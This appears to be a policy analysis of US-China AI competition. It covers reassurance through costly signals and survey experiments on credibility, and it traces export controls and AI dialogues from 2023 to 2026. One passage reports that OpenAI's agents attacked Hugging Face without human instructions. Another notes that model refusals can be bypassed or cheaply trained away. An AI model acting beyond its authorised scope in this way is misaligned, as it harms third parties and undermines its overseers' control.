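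Patell and Guest argue that sunk costs do not separate sincere countries from insincere ones when a decisive advantage is at stake. Suppose a preventive war would leave the United States 20 points worse off, and dominance would be worth 50 points to an aggressive American government but nothing to a restrained one. If a sunk cost would prevent the war, a restrained government would accept one of up to 20 points. An aggressive government would accept up to 70, because it would avoid the war and gain dominance. Any sunk cost high enough to deter the aggressive government would therefore deter the restrained one too. Instalment costs have the same weakness. The research in the table is an especially poor signal because developers already want their models to follow instructions.

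A pause in AI training may not prove the stronger side's good intentions. A pause uses up some of the lead, which spending money does not, but an aggressive government might still accept one to avoid a war.

Tying one's hands, by accepting a penalty for breaking a promise, can work in principle, but the penalty has to be at least as large as the gain from dominance. Embarrassment is unlikely to be enough. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a rival, especially if the United States benefited. Foreign governments usually punish a broken promise in later dealings, and a dominant America would have less need of their cooperation.

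Patell and Guest suggest raising the political penalty by requiring the president to consult Congress before using force against another state. This requirement would need careful wording. A 2014 war powers bill defined a significant armed conflict as a combat operation that involved members of the armed forces and lasted, or was expected to last, more than a week. An attack with AI-derived weapons might involve no soldiers and end much sooner.

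Other measures would need no new technology either. The government could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into model specifications, the documents that describe how a developer wants its AI to behave. It could appoint officials with a record of respecting that sovereignty, and tell more members of Congress about secret AI weapons programmes. Patell and Guest think none of these would be enough alone, though several together might be. They also warn that new rules for AI weapons could convince a rival that such weapons were on the way.

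Reducible costs create a penalty that doesn't depend on anyone's outrage. In the chip example, the United States could use its chips remotely as long as it kept its promise, but the host country could seize or destroy them if the United States attacked. The two governments would have to agree on how many chips to put at risk. Congress might not accept a number large enough to deter an aggressive government, and a country with far more powerful AI might consider the chips a small loss. The United States could also try to recover the chips by force, but it would have to do so at the same time as it attacked its rival.

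### Removing the option to attack

The United States could try to make it impossible for itself to attack, rather than just giving itself more to lose by attacking. Patell and Guest call this a foreclosure guarantee. For example, it could build only AI systems that lacked the abilities needed to dominate another country, or that refused to use them even when ordered to. A rival that could confirm this would not have to trust American intentions.

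Nobody yet knows how to provide such a guarantee. Users can still get AI models to do things that their developers tried to prevent, and anyone with a model's weights can cheaply undo its training to refuse. Rivals would also have to confirm there was no secret system without the guarantee, which could require tracking large amounts of computing power across the United States. Even a system that refused all weapons work might invent something with military uses or help build a successor that didn't refuse. Developers could try to make the refusal permanent, but that would make it harder to correct a system that had learned the wrong goals.

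Weapons raise similar difficulties. Patell and Guest consider "active shields", which could fire only in response to an attack. These shields would have to make up a large share of the American arsenal, since otherwise the United States could attack with the rest. They would also have to be hard to fool. A government that wanted to strike first might feed them false evidence of an attack, while an enemy might hide a real attack to keep the shields locked.

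A simpler restriction would disable a missile when it entered a rival's airspace. This would depend only on the missile's location, not on who had started the war. But it would make the missile useless for retaliation against that rival unless someone could lift the restriction, and the ability to lift it would weaken the guarantee.

### How much doubt a rival can accept

An appendix to the paper gives the conditions under which a possible change in American intentions would make a rival attack early, even though it believes the current American government. Let *c* be the rival's loss from a preventive war, and let *V* be its larger loss if the United States dominated it. Let *p* be the chance that a restrained America has become aggressive by the time it can dominate the rival.

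1. If the rival attacks early, it loses *c*.
2. If it waits, it loses *V* with probability *p* and nothing otherwise, for an expected loss of *pV*.
3. It therefore waits only if *pV* is no more than *c*, which means that *p* can be at most *c*/*V*.

If the rival rates the harm from war at 20 and the harm from domination at 100, it can accept up to a 20 percent chance that American intentions will change. If it rates domination at 400, it can accept only a 5 percent chance. Proof that the current president is sincere would not be enough if the rival thought the next one might be different.

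Patell and Guest present a change of leader as a way for tied hands to fail, but that can happen only when the penalty for breaking the promise is too small. In their model of tied hands, even an aggressive government keeps its promise if the penalty is at least as large as its gain from dominance, so a change of leader would then do no harm. Washington therefore has more to gain from a penalty that a later president cannot cancel than from further evidence that the current one is sincere.

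The calculation also assumes that the United States is certain to be able to dominate its rivals. Patell and Guest conclude that reassurance is very difficult in that case, and might take a combination of many policies and technical breakthroughs. Reassurance becomes much easier if the rival is unsure that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States will get one, or that it would use it. Suppose the rival's limit is still 20 percent. If it gives each of the first two conditions a 50 percent chance, the chance that both hold is 25 percent. Even if it thought a dominant United States was 80 percent likely to attack, the overall risk would be 20 percent, so it could still wait.

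A rival may also expect the lead to be temporary, in which case the promise has to hold only until the rival catches up. These are good reasons to make an offer early, while the lead is modest and its consequences are uncertain. American talk of a permanent or commanding lead makes the promise harder to believe, because it encourages rivals to think that dominance is possible and intended.

However, China has other responses that would harm it much less than war, and it would need more reassurance before giving those up. Suppose that China would lose 5 points by racing but halve its risk of being dominated. In the example where domination means a loss of 100 points, China would choose to race once *p* exceeded 10 percent, well before it would consider an attack. Enough reassurance to prevent a war might therefore not be enough to secure a mutual slowdown.

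### Experiments on power and past restraint

Cebul and colleagues used a nationally representative survey of 1,028 Americans in March 2018 to test how people judge a stronger country's promises. Respondents played a policy adviser in an imaginary crisis in 2025, in which China demanded that the United States recognise its claim to the Diaoyu Islands, which Japan administers as the Senkakus. China threatened to put pressure on American forces in the region if the United States refused, and said it looked forward to peaceful relations.

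The researchers randomly varied two facts. Some respondents read that China had military superiority in the region, and others that the United States did. Some read that China had kept an earlier agreement with Vietnam over another group of islands, and others that it had since pressed Vietnam for more. Respondents then rated, on five-point scales, how likely China was to carry out its threat if the United States refused, and how likely it was to cause trouble even if the United States agreed.

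Chinese superiority reduced belief in China's assurances by about 0.18 points and raised belief in its threat by about 0.40. A record of restraint towards Vietnam raised belief in the assurances by about 0.34 points and had no detectable effect on belief in the threat. Cebul and colleagues estimate that this record made respondents about 13 percent less willing to resist China's demand. In this experiment, a stronger country could make its promises more believable through past restraint without making its threats less believable.

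On balance, Chinese superiority made respondents more willing to give in, because it strengthened the threat by more than it weakened the assurance, so these results don't show that the stronger side should give up its advantage. Chinese superiority also explained less than 1 percent of the variation in how far respondents believed the assurance. But the typical respondent thought China was as likely as not to carry out its threat, so extra power could still make the threat much more convincing. Cebul and colleagues suggest that where a threat is already credible, more power may mainly damage the assurance. This may describe American chip controls, since Washington has already imposed them. A Chinese official would have little reason to doubt that Washington could tighten them, but more reason to doubt that it would lift them.

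Cebul and colleagues also propose, without testing the idea, that assurances are especially important when future demands are likely to resemble the current one. Limits on AI fit this description well. If China accepted a ceiling on one generation of models, it might expect the United States to ask for a lower one on the next.

### Experiments on costly signals

Quek tested the four kinds of cost on 1,707 American adults in December 2017, using Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks. Each respondent read that Country X had threatened to go to war unless Country Z withdrew from a disputed territory. Quek randomly assigned each respondent one kind of cost and set it at 0, 2 or 10 on a scale that ran from "costless" to "extremely costly". Respondents rated how likely X was to carry out its threat, from 0 to 6. The table shows the average ratings.

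| Kind of cost | No cost | Low cost | High cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk cost | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Instalment cost | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible cost | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

When the cost was low, only reducible costs made the threat more believable than a costless one. Threats with low sunk costs, tied hands or instalment costs scored slightly worse than a costless threat, though the differences were small enough to be due to chance. When the cost was high, sunk costs and tied hands clearly made the threat more believable, but instalment costs did not clearly do so.

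Quek studied threats of war, so these results apply to promises of restraint only by analogy. A country that takes on a reducible cost to make a threat recovers that cost by fighting, whereas in Patell and Guest's version it recovers its chips by keeping the peace. The difference matters especially for sunk costs, which worked in the experiment but Patell and Guest expect to fail as reassurance.

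Subject to that caution, the experiment suggests that a small opening gesture, such as a brief pause in AI training, may do no more to persuade Beijing than a speech would. Osgood's GRIT begins with small concessions, so it would have the same difficulty at first, although Osgood expected trust to build over a series of steps and Quek's respondents saw only one signal. The United States might do better to open with a deposit it could recover. For example, it could place some computing power in a third country and regain full control once it had kept to an agreed slowdown.

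### Seeing the other side's point of view

A different approach is to help each side understand how its actions look to the other. Kertzer, Brutger and Quek (2024), in *Perspective Taking and the Security Dilemma*, tested this with a survey experiment in China and the United States. They found evidence of the thinking behind a security dilemma, especially among Chinese respondents.

Taking the other country's perspective changed which policies respondents preferred, but it often made them favour escalation over cooperation. Kertzer and colleagues conclude that scholars have overstated how much empathy helps. *Perceiving a Competitor* (Abbe, 2026), an American military monograph on how the two countries perceive each other, also identifies risks in relying on empathy. A plausible explanation for the escalation is that people's existing beliefs about a rival shape how they imagine its perspective.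 Someone who thinks China is frightened may decide to reassure it, while someone who thinks it is hostile may imagine its plans more vividly and prepare for the worst.

American officials who design an offer by asking how they would react in Beijing's place may wrongly assume that Beijing will see a temporary control as temporary or a promise of parity as generous. Asking Chinese experts would be a better test, though they might have their own reasons to sound unconvinced.

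### From survey respondents to governments

Survey experiments are good at testing whether one piece of information changes people's beliefs, because researchers randomly choose who receives it, but they cannot show how much a similar change would affect a government. Respondents risk nothing by being wrong and have no intelligence reports to check. A shift of 0.18 points on a five-point scale could correspond to a large change in government policy or to none.

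Some evidence suggests that political leaders reason much as the public does. Kertzer (2022), in *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior*, compared 162 pairs of results from experiments on political elites and ordinary citizens, and found that political scientists tend to exaggerate the differences. In a study of members of Israel's parliament, Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon (2018) found that sunk costs and tied hands affected how both leaders and the public judged a country's resolve. But how far the leaders believed these signals varied considerably with their general views about foreign policy. A signal might therefore convince one faction in Beijing but not another.

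Leaders also rarely assess a rival alone. *Diplomacy by Committee* (Wayne et al., 2025) reports a large experiment in which groups began with higher estimates of an adversary's resolve than individuals did, and changed their minds less when new information arrived. If the same is true of judgements about restraint, a committee of Chinese leaders that already distrusted Washington would be harder to persuade than the surveys suggest.

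The surveys also differ from the situation in which a hedged strategy would operate. Cebul and colleagues asked Americans about Chinese promises, but a hedged strategy depends on whether Chinese leaders believe American ones. The surveys also described disputes over territory, which changes hands visibly, while a government can hide software. The experiments therefore support the claim that power makes promises less believable and past restraint makes them more believable, but they can't reliably show how large either effect would be with AI.

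### A strong position and a believable offer

A larger lead protects the United States if it wrongly trusts China, but also makes US promises easier to break. In the worked example of a hedge, this would lower the probability that a willing China believes the offer.

A lead may also affect how Americans see China. Pomeroy finds in *The Damocles Delusion* that feeling their country is powerful makes people perceive greater threats, because it leads them to rely more on gut feeling and prior beliefs. If American officials react this way, a growing lead could make them more likely to suspect China wrongly, even as it made some trust less risky.

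Yet an American offer would not be more useful if the United States were weaker. If China expected to overtake the United States within a few months, it might believe an American promise to slow down but see no reason to give anything in return. Cebul and colleagues argue that a target needs to believe both that defiance will bring punishment and that compliance will prevent it. The Soviet Union had little reason to trade away its SS-20s while it thought NATO's missiles might never arrive. *Damned If They Do, Damned If They Don't*, an article on the "assurance dilemma," argues that even severe and believable threats can fail when the target doubts that compliance will prevent punishment.

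An agreement is therefore more likely when China has a reason to bargain and believes the offer. The figures below are invented, but they show how a lead could be too short or too long for this purpose.

| American lead | Chance that China wants to bargain | Chance that it then believes the offer | Chance of a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 20% | 90% | 18% |
| 7 months | 60% | 60% | 36% |
| 24 months | 90% | 20% | 18% |

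Nobody has measured how either probability changes with the length of the lead, so the best length could be quite different. If a record of keeping agreements raised China's belief in the last row from 20 to 40 percent, the chance of a deal would double to 36 percent without the United States having to shorten its lead. The survey of Americans suggests that a record of restraint would not weaken American threats either.

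Washington could start to build such a record with smaller bargains, such as releasing a promised batch of chips on time or ending a temporary restriction when it said it would. Cebul and colleagues think that one conspicuous act can establish a reputation, but that reputations fade unless later behaviour renews them. Some reputations are also tied to a particular leader, so a new president might have to earn Beijing's trust again.

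## American export controls and AI talks with China, 2023 to 2026

On several occasions since October 2023, Washington has tightened its chip controls within weeks of meeting Chinese leaders to discuss the dangers of AI. These episodes are the closest thing to a real-world test of whether sending mixed signals undermines both the pursuit of a lead and the offer of restraint. The signs of harm to the talks would be China refusing to meet, stalling, or demanding relief from the controls, and the sign of harm to the controls would be Washington softening or delaying them to keep the talks going.

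### Woodside, Geneva and Lima

On 17 October 2023, the Commerce Department tightened the chip controls it had introduced a year earlier. Nvidia had designed two chips for China, the A800 and H800, that stayed within the original limits because they exchanged data with other chips more slowly. The new rules based the limits on processing power instead, so they covered both chips. They also required licenses for exports to dozens of other countries, partly to stop Chinese companies from getting the chips there.

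Four weeks later, President Biden met Xi Jinping at Woodside, near San Francisco. The new chip rules had evidently not stopped China from talking. According to the White House, the two leaders affirmed the need to address the risks of advanced AI through government talks. The Los Angeles Times reports that Xi and his foreign minister seemed serious about wanting an emergency channel for AI, like the hotlines between nuclear powers.

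The two governments gave different accounts of the talks in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The American side said it had raised concerns about the misuse of AI by China and others, Keaten and Chan reported in *In first AI dialogue, US cites 'misuse' of AI by China*. The Chinese government said its delegates had rebuked the United States over "restrictions and pressure". Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese delegates dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to export controls. The same day, Biden announced higher tariffs on Chinese goods, including semiconductors.

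Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, later told the newspaper that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability "as being a trap". This could explain what happened in Geneva. American export controls already kept China from buying the best chips, so it had reason to be suspicious when the United States proposed more limits. But Sullivan also said that Chinese officials were less convinced than Americans that AGI was coming, so the danger of losing control of it seemed abstract to them. They might have shown little interest in the subject even without the export controls. The two governments did not hold a second round of talks while Biden was in office.

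In July 2024 China suspended consultations with the United States on nuclear arms control, which had resumed only the previous November, and blamed American arms sales to Taiwan. Beijing was clearly willing to sacrifice security talks to protest against another American policy, though in this case the policy was not chip export controls.

Biden and Xi still reached an agreement on AI when they met in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024, affirming that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement did allow AI in nuclear command systems, where it could help detect an attack or advise the people deciding how to respond. Neither side gave up much, because neither was known to want a machine to make the decision. Sullivan valued the agreement mainly as proof that the two countries could agree on something about AI.

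On 2 December, 16 days after the Lima meeting, Washington announced new controls on chipmaking equipment and on the high-bandwidth memory used in AI chips. China retaliated by banning exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, minerals used in products from chips to military equipment. It did not withdraw from the Lima statement.

### A year without AI talks

Sullivan says he urged the incoming Trump administration to continue the AI dialogue, but that it took a more laissez-faire view and did not seem particularly interested. This makes 2025 a useful comparison, because Washington had no AI talks with China to protect. If it softened its controls that year, it must have had other reasons.

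The Trump administration softened the export controls several times. In April 2025 it restricted sales of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had made for China, and in July it agreed to allow them again. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, said the reversal was part of an agreement over rare-earth magnets. In late October, Trump and Xi agreed to a trade truce in Busan, South Korea, under which Washington suspended its rule on the subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) announced that China would effectively eliminate its controls on rare earths and stop retaliating against American chipmakers. In December Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200 to China, with the American government taking a quarter of the revenue.

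The H200 decision was the largest of these concessions, but it led to very little trade because Beijing told Chinese companies to hold off on buying the chips. The following September, Stan (2026) found in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* that the licensed chips were still not selling.

Beijing turned down the relief it was offered and asked instead for concessions that would help it make its own chips, which suggests that its complaints about export controls are not simply demands for more American chips. The episode provides little evidence about whether China would agree to restraint in exchange for a better concession, since Trump did not ask for any restraint in return.

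### Mythos and the Beijing summit

The administration became more open to talks in the spring of 2026, while still putting pressure on China. The Los Angeles Times attributes the reversal to alarm in both capitals over Claude Mythos Preview, which people in government and the industry regarded as an unprecedented cyberweapon. Officials quietly explored reviving talks on an emergency channel before Trump's visit to Beijing in May. In April the White House accused Chinese actors of "industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models, though it did not accuse the Chinese government of endorsing them.

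Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department under Biden and attended the Geneva talks, warned against taking Chinese modesty at face value. He told the Los Angeles Times that Mythos had impressed Chinese engineers "to the point of despair", which suggests that they are interested in the frontier. According to the newspaper, China has a pattern of winning concessions by claiming to be behind, as some in Washington believe it did when it joined the World Trade Organization. American officials who hold this view suspect that Chinese diplomacy is also a trap.

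After meeting Xi, Trump said they had discussed "possibly working together for guardrails" on AI. The Star's *Trump says he discussed AI guardrails, Nvidia’s chips with Xi* (2026) reports that when reporters asked what kind, he replied that he meant the standard ones. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson saying the two presidents had agreed to hold talks between their governments.

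Chinese scholars had modest hopes for the meeting. Fudan University's *Prospects for the AI agenda at the 2026 China-US summit in Beijing* (2026) asked whether the two countries could move from a "procedural breakthrough" to practical cooperation and risk management. A later Fudan University (2026) commentary called the long-term prospects promising and judged that the summit had created a more pragmatic framework for dialogue on AI. The Next Web also saw Trump's remarks more as a signal about procedure than as a policy announcement.

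At the summit, the two governments dealt with trade separately, setting up a Board of Trade for "non-sensitive goods". That limit excluded advanced chips, AI and export controls, according to an analysis from the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR). The exclusion kept the hardest disputes from holding up deals on farm goods and energy. It also left Beijing without an agreed forum for its complaints about chips, so the AI dialogue was an obvious place to raise them.

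### A channel for AI incidents

In July, Reuters reported that the two governments would hold AI talks in September, before Xi visited Washington. Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) noted that these would be the first under Trump. According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese state media and commentators said Washington was interested in talks because it feared that Beijing was getting the upper hand, particularly after China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries at a Shanghai conference. They also expected further American controls, which they thought would only make Chinese companies more self-sufficient.

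The talks went ahead while Trump was rejecting guardrails in public, as Roytburg (2026) described in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*. At the summit in late September, he and Xi announced that their countries had established a Super Intelligence Dialogue and agreed to set up a channel for communicating about incidents. The dialogue is meant "to exchange views on risks and benefits", according to the White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). Trump prefers to call AI in general "super intelligence", so the dialogue is not limited to systems far beyond human ability.

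The fact sheet left most of the channel's design open. The Greek technology site InfoCom noted that it gave no starting date and did not specify which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. Experts interviewed by VOA, the American government's international broadcaster, described what the two governments would still need to do:

- **Learn about incidents at home.** Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said each government would first need to make its own large AI companies report serious incidents.
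- **Agree on a threshold.** Triolo suggested that an AI agent breaking into websites in either country could trigger a notification. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shut down a hospital.
- **Decide who takes the call.** Triolo thought the channel would need technical staff. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, said that an incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both leaders.

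Such a channel would be useful even to governments that were racing. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, they acted without human instructions. If similar agents had attacked a Chinese power company, Beijing could easily have mistaken the attack for an American operation. A quick explanation might prevent retaliation if Beijing believed it. But a government could also use the channel to pass off a deliberate attack as an accident. Triolo also warned that the channel's survival would depend on how well it protected sensitive information.

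Trump said none of this would slow American companies. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* quotes him saying that the United States is "not going to be putting on brakes", and that the Chinese wanted to stop American progress because America was far ahead. He put the lead at a year or more, compared with ChinaTalk's estimate of six to seven months. His suspicion that the other side wants limits in order to gain an advantage resembles the one Sullivan attributes to Beijing.

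### New chip rules before Shenzhen

Nine days before the next meeting, due in Shenzhen on 19 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent previewed the AI dialogue in a speech in New York. According to Head Topics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026), he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. He also said they should have no illusions about their differences and would keep competing for supremacy.

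On 15 November the Commerce Department released a rule to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced American chips in other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security's official announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), says that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. Bessent's Treasury was therefore responsible for both the friendliest and the most hostile American step of that week. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) interprets the unusual wording as a sign that the government disagreed internally over whether to issue the rule.

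National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that they know will give a company with Chinese headquarters or a Chinese parent more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". This measure multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles. An H200 scores about 15,800, so the limit equals roughly 760 of them. The rule can also apply to chips that are already installed if the data centre later starts renting them to Chinese customers.

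Renting had become an important source of computing power for China. The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* reports that the Institute for Progress had forecast that overseas data centres would supply nearly a third of the country's advanced computing power by the end of 2027, and smuggled chips another 7 percent. The November controls could matter more than the H200 licences did if Washington enforces them well.

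China's commerce ministry said the restrictions violated understandings between the two leaders and threatened countermeasures. The rule took effect on the day Trump and Xi met.

### What the Shenzhen meeting produced

Xi nevertheless welcomed Trump at the airport, the first time as president that he had done so for a foreign leader. According to the Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should work together to guard against the safety risks of AI and keep it under human control. Both sides promised more cooperation on AI, according to the Chinese readout described in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

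American officials described somewhat larger results the next day. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that Trump said he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails", but did not say what they contained or when the two governments would negotiate them. Bessent told CNBC the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions and that AI should not authorise a major operation on its own.

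Bessent's version would go well beyond the Lima statement, which covered only nuclear weapons. But *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, on the Czech site Volný, notes that the Chinese foreign ministry mentioned human control without naming any limits on military systems. It also asks whether a commander would have to approve each strike or only the operation as a whole. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would check compliance. Until both governments publish the same text, it is safer to treat human control as a shared attitude than as an agreement.

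Trump had also sent conflicting messages during the trip. CNA reports that he told the other leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI and told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted moderate safety rules. The two positions are compatible if he prefers a bilateral deal to an international one, but a Chinese official would still have to guess what he was prepared to sign.

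### Did the controls harm the talks?

The table compares each meeting with the two predictions.

| Meeting | Did China refuse, stall or demand relief? | Did Washington soften or delay controls? |
|---|---|---|
| Woodside, November 2023 | No, it agreed to talks a month after new chip rules | No |
| Geneva, May 2024 | Yes, it turned to export controls, and no second round followed | No |
| Lima, November 2024 | No, it agreed to the nuclear statement | No, it added controls 16 days later |
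| Beijing, May 2026 | It asked for relief but agreed to a dialogue | It had already approved H200 sales |
| Washington, September 2026 | No, it agreed to an incident channel | No known change |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | It protested and threatened countermeasures, but met anyway | It issued one rule and postponed others |

China has demanded relief from chip controls more than once, but it has not refused to discuss AI because of them. It agreed to talks or joint statements soon after Washington tightened the rules in 2023, and again within days of the 2026 rule. The strong version of the prediction, that pressure makes dialogue impossible, is therefore wrong.

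The export controls seem to have been only one reason the AI talks stalled. In Geneva, the controls helped turn a conversation about safety into an argument about trade, and the momentum from Woodside was lost. The American election and the Chinese delegates' lack of interest in runaway AI also contributed to that loss. Trump's indifference contributed as much as Beijing did to the long gap that followed.

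The revival of talks in 2026 is evidence that the two sides' sense of danger matters more than the severity of the controls. The United States was still restricting China's access to the best chips, but both governments now urgently needed to discuss Mythos. Washington had also loosened some controls by then, which complicates the comparison. But China was refusing to buy the H200s, so access to them is unlikely to be why it agreed to talk.

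Xi also wanted to keep meeting Trump to preserve the trade truce and keep relations stable before a Communist Party leadership congress in 2027. China's attendance therefore doesn't show that it believed American assurances about AI. It may have seen the AI dialogue as an undemanding part of a relationship it valued for other reasons.

Several Chinese scholars describe the November controls as a problem to contain, not a reason to break off relations. Zhao Minghao of Fudan University told The Straits Times that Beijing was keeping the chip dispute separate from the truce while retaining a "re-escalation switch" in case Washington went further. On 24 November the commerce ministry extended its suspension of the minerals ban until 10 January, when the rest of the truce expires. Zhu Feng of Nanjing University thought the summit would not change the American decision to compete. He Weiwen of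 the Center for China and Globalization told the Global Times that Washington needed to take concrete steps to undo the harm.

Others attributed the mixed signals more to American disunity than to deceit. Zhou Mi, a researcher at the commerce ministry, said that Beijing recognised that American agencies had "different practices" and was being patient while Washington made up its mind. This view helps protect the dialogue, because Beijing can blame the controls on officials other than Trump. But it also makes his offers less valuable, because China could believe he was sincere and still doubt that he could deliver. Guo Shan of Hutong Research told CNA that Chinese officials "don't really know who they can talk to", and that AI safety talks had probably become less likely since a scandal over Nvidia chips allegedly diverted to China. She also thought Trump had less room to keep his promises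 after Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November.

### Did the talks weaken the controls?

There is little sign that the Biden administration eased export controls for the sake of AI talks with China. It tightened them shortly before the 2023 Woodside summit and again shortly after the 2024 Lima meeting. It may have held back the December 2024 rules until the Lima meeting was over, but its months of negotiations with allies whose companies make chipmaking equipment could also explain the timing. Even if it did wait, a delay of a few weeks would have been a small concession in return for the Lima statement.

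Trump has softened or postponed controls much more often, and he has openly linked one delay to diplomacy. When he was asked before Shenzhen about divisions over how hard to press Beijing, he said, "I don't think you want to insult China just before you get there." CNA cites American media reports that he had put off tougher chip limits. This is the best evidence for the second prediction. But the meeting he was protecting covered tariffs, farm exports and Taiwan as well as AI, and nothing suggests that the AI dialogue alone would have persuaded him to wait.

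Commercial interests better explain most of the softening. The H20, subsidiary and H200 decisions all came in 2025, when there were no AI talks. China's hold over rare earths gave Washington a strong reason for at least the first two. American companies wanted the sales, and both Lutnick and Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, argued for them. Before Shenzhen, Bessent complained that Lutnick's Commerce Department was delaying restrictions on some Nvidia chips. After the trip, Trump told reporters that he wanted to sell China only older chips, but also that China would make its own if America sold none.

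Domestic politics also helps explain the tightening. The Straits Times reports that the Republican defeat in the midterms and allegations that Huang had an affair with a suspected Chinese spy gave momentum to officials who wanted stricter controls. Those officials acted before the summit ended. Trump then lobbied Nvidia to bring Huang back. Dennis Wilder, a former CIA official, called this a "huge victory" for the Chinese because it showed that Trump believes in technology exports to China whatever other officials want.

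The dispute continued as the leaders prepared to meet again in Miami on 14 and 15 December. At the end of November, Washington warned American companies that they could lose their assets under new Chinese regulations if they complied with American sanctions or export controls. China's commerce ministry accused Washington of double standards, according to Sky News Arabia, and called for an end to unilateral restrictions.

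### Nobody has offered to slow down

In three years, the two governments have discussed misuse, nuclear decisions, incident reports, model testing and human control of weapons. Neither has announced a commitment to slow AI development. Trump has ruled out a slowdown by the United States, and Xi's call for human control does not imply that China would slow down. The "joint guardrails" might eventually include a limit on development, but no published version includes one.

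This limits what we can learn from the record about a hedged strategy. The United States has competed and talked at the same time, but it has not made China an offer of restraint. China has had to decide only whether to attend meetings and endorse principles that required little of it. If Washington asked it to limit its best models, Beijing would have much more to lose by trusting the United States, and the controls might then do damage that they have not done so far. Amodei's proposal, which the Global Times attacked, came closer to such an offer, but it was not American policy.

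### Three ways to run the talks

Chris McGuire, of the Council on Foreign Relations, favours combining a narrow dialogue with maximum pressure. He told a panel after the September summit that its limited results might already be close to the most the relationship could support. He thinks larger agreements are hard to reach because China is close enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up. He still thinks talks can help each government understand the risks and build some confidence.

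The record partly supports McGuire. Narrow talks have survived considerable pressure, but that does not show they would survive maximum pressure. Beijing did not retaliate in November partly because it was waiting to see how strictly Washington would enforce the new rule, and it could still withhold minerals. McGuire's approach also offers China no American restraint in exchange for Chinese restraint, so it protects the United States from trusting China wrongly but does little to correct unfounded suspicion.

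MacCarthy and Schonander would keep export controls out of the AI talks. This would address the problem in Geneva, where a grievance about chips displaced the discussion of safety. It would also make it harder for Beijing to demand looser controls in exchange for an incident channel. The Board of Trade is a partial precedent, because both governments agreed to leave sensitive technology off its agenda.

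Keeping export controls off the agenda would require China's consent, but the Chinese delegates in Geneva raised the controls because they considered them part of the subject. Beijing might accept the exclusion if it had another place to discuss chips. Washington would also have to avoid announcing new controls in the week of a meeting, because Chinese officials would still hear about them. And the United States would give up the chance to trade chips for a slowdown, at least in those talks.

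Beall proposes that the two countries coordinate below a floor and compete freely above it. The Lima statement is a good example of a floor, because both countries are safer if humans control nuclear weapons, regardless of which has the better AI. The incident channel could be another. Neither requires the leader to give up its lead or the follower to accept second place, which may be why the two governments agreed on them.

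The main difficulty is deciding how high to set the floor. It might include a requirement to test models for dangerous abilities before release, but it would not include a limit on how capable the models could become, because that would restrict the competition Beall wants to leave free. A low floor would therefore reduce accidents and misunderstandings without giving researchers more time to make powerful systems safe.

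All three approaches could produce the same incident channel. They differ more in how American negotiators would respond if their Chinese counterparts asked for access to better chips, though none of the responses would give China a reason to slow down. Under McGuire's approach, they would refuse and keep tightening the controls. Under MacCarthy and Schonander's, they would send the request to another forum. Under Beall's, they would presumably treat chips as part of the competition and bring the talks back to the shared danger.
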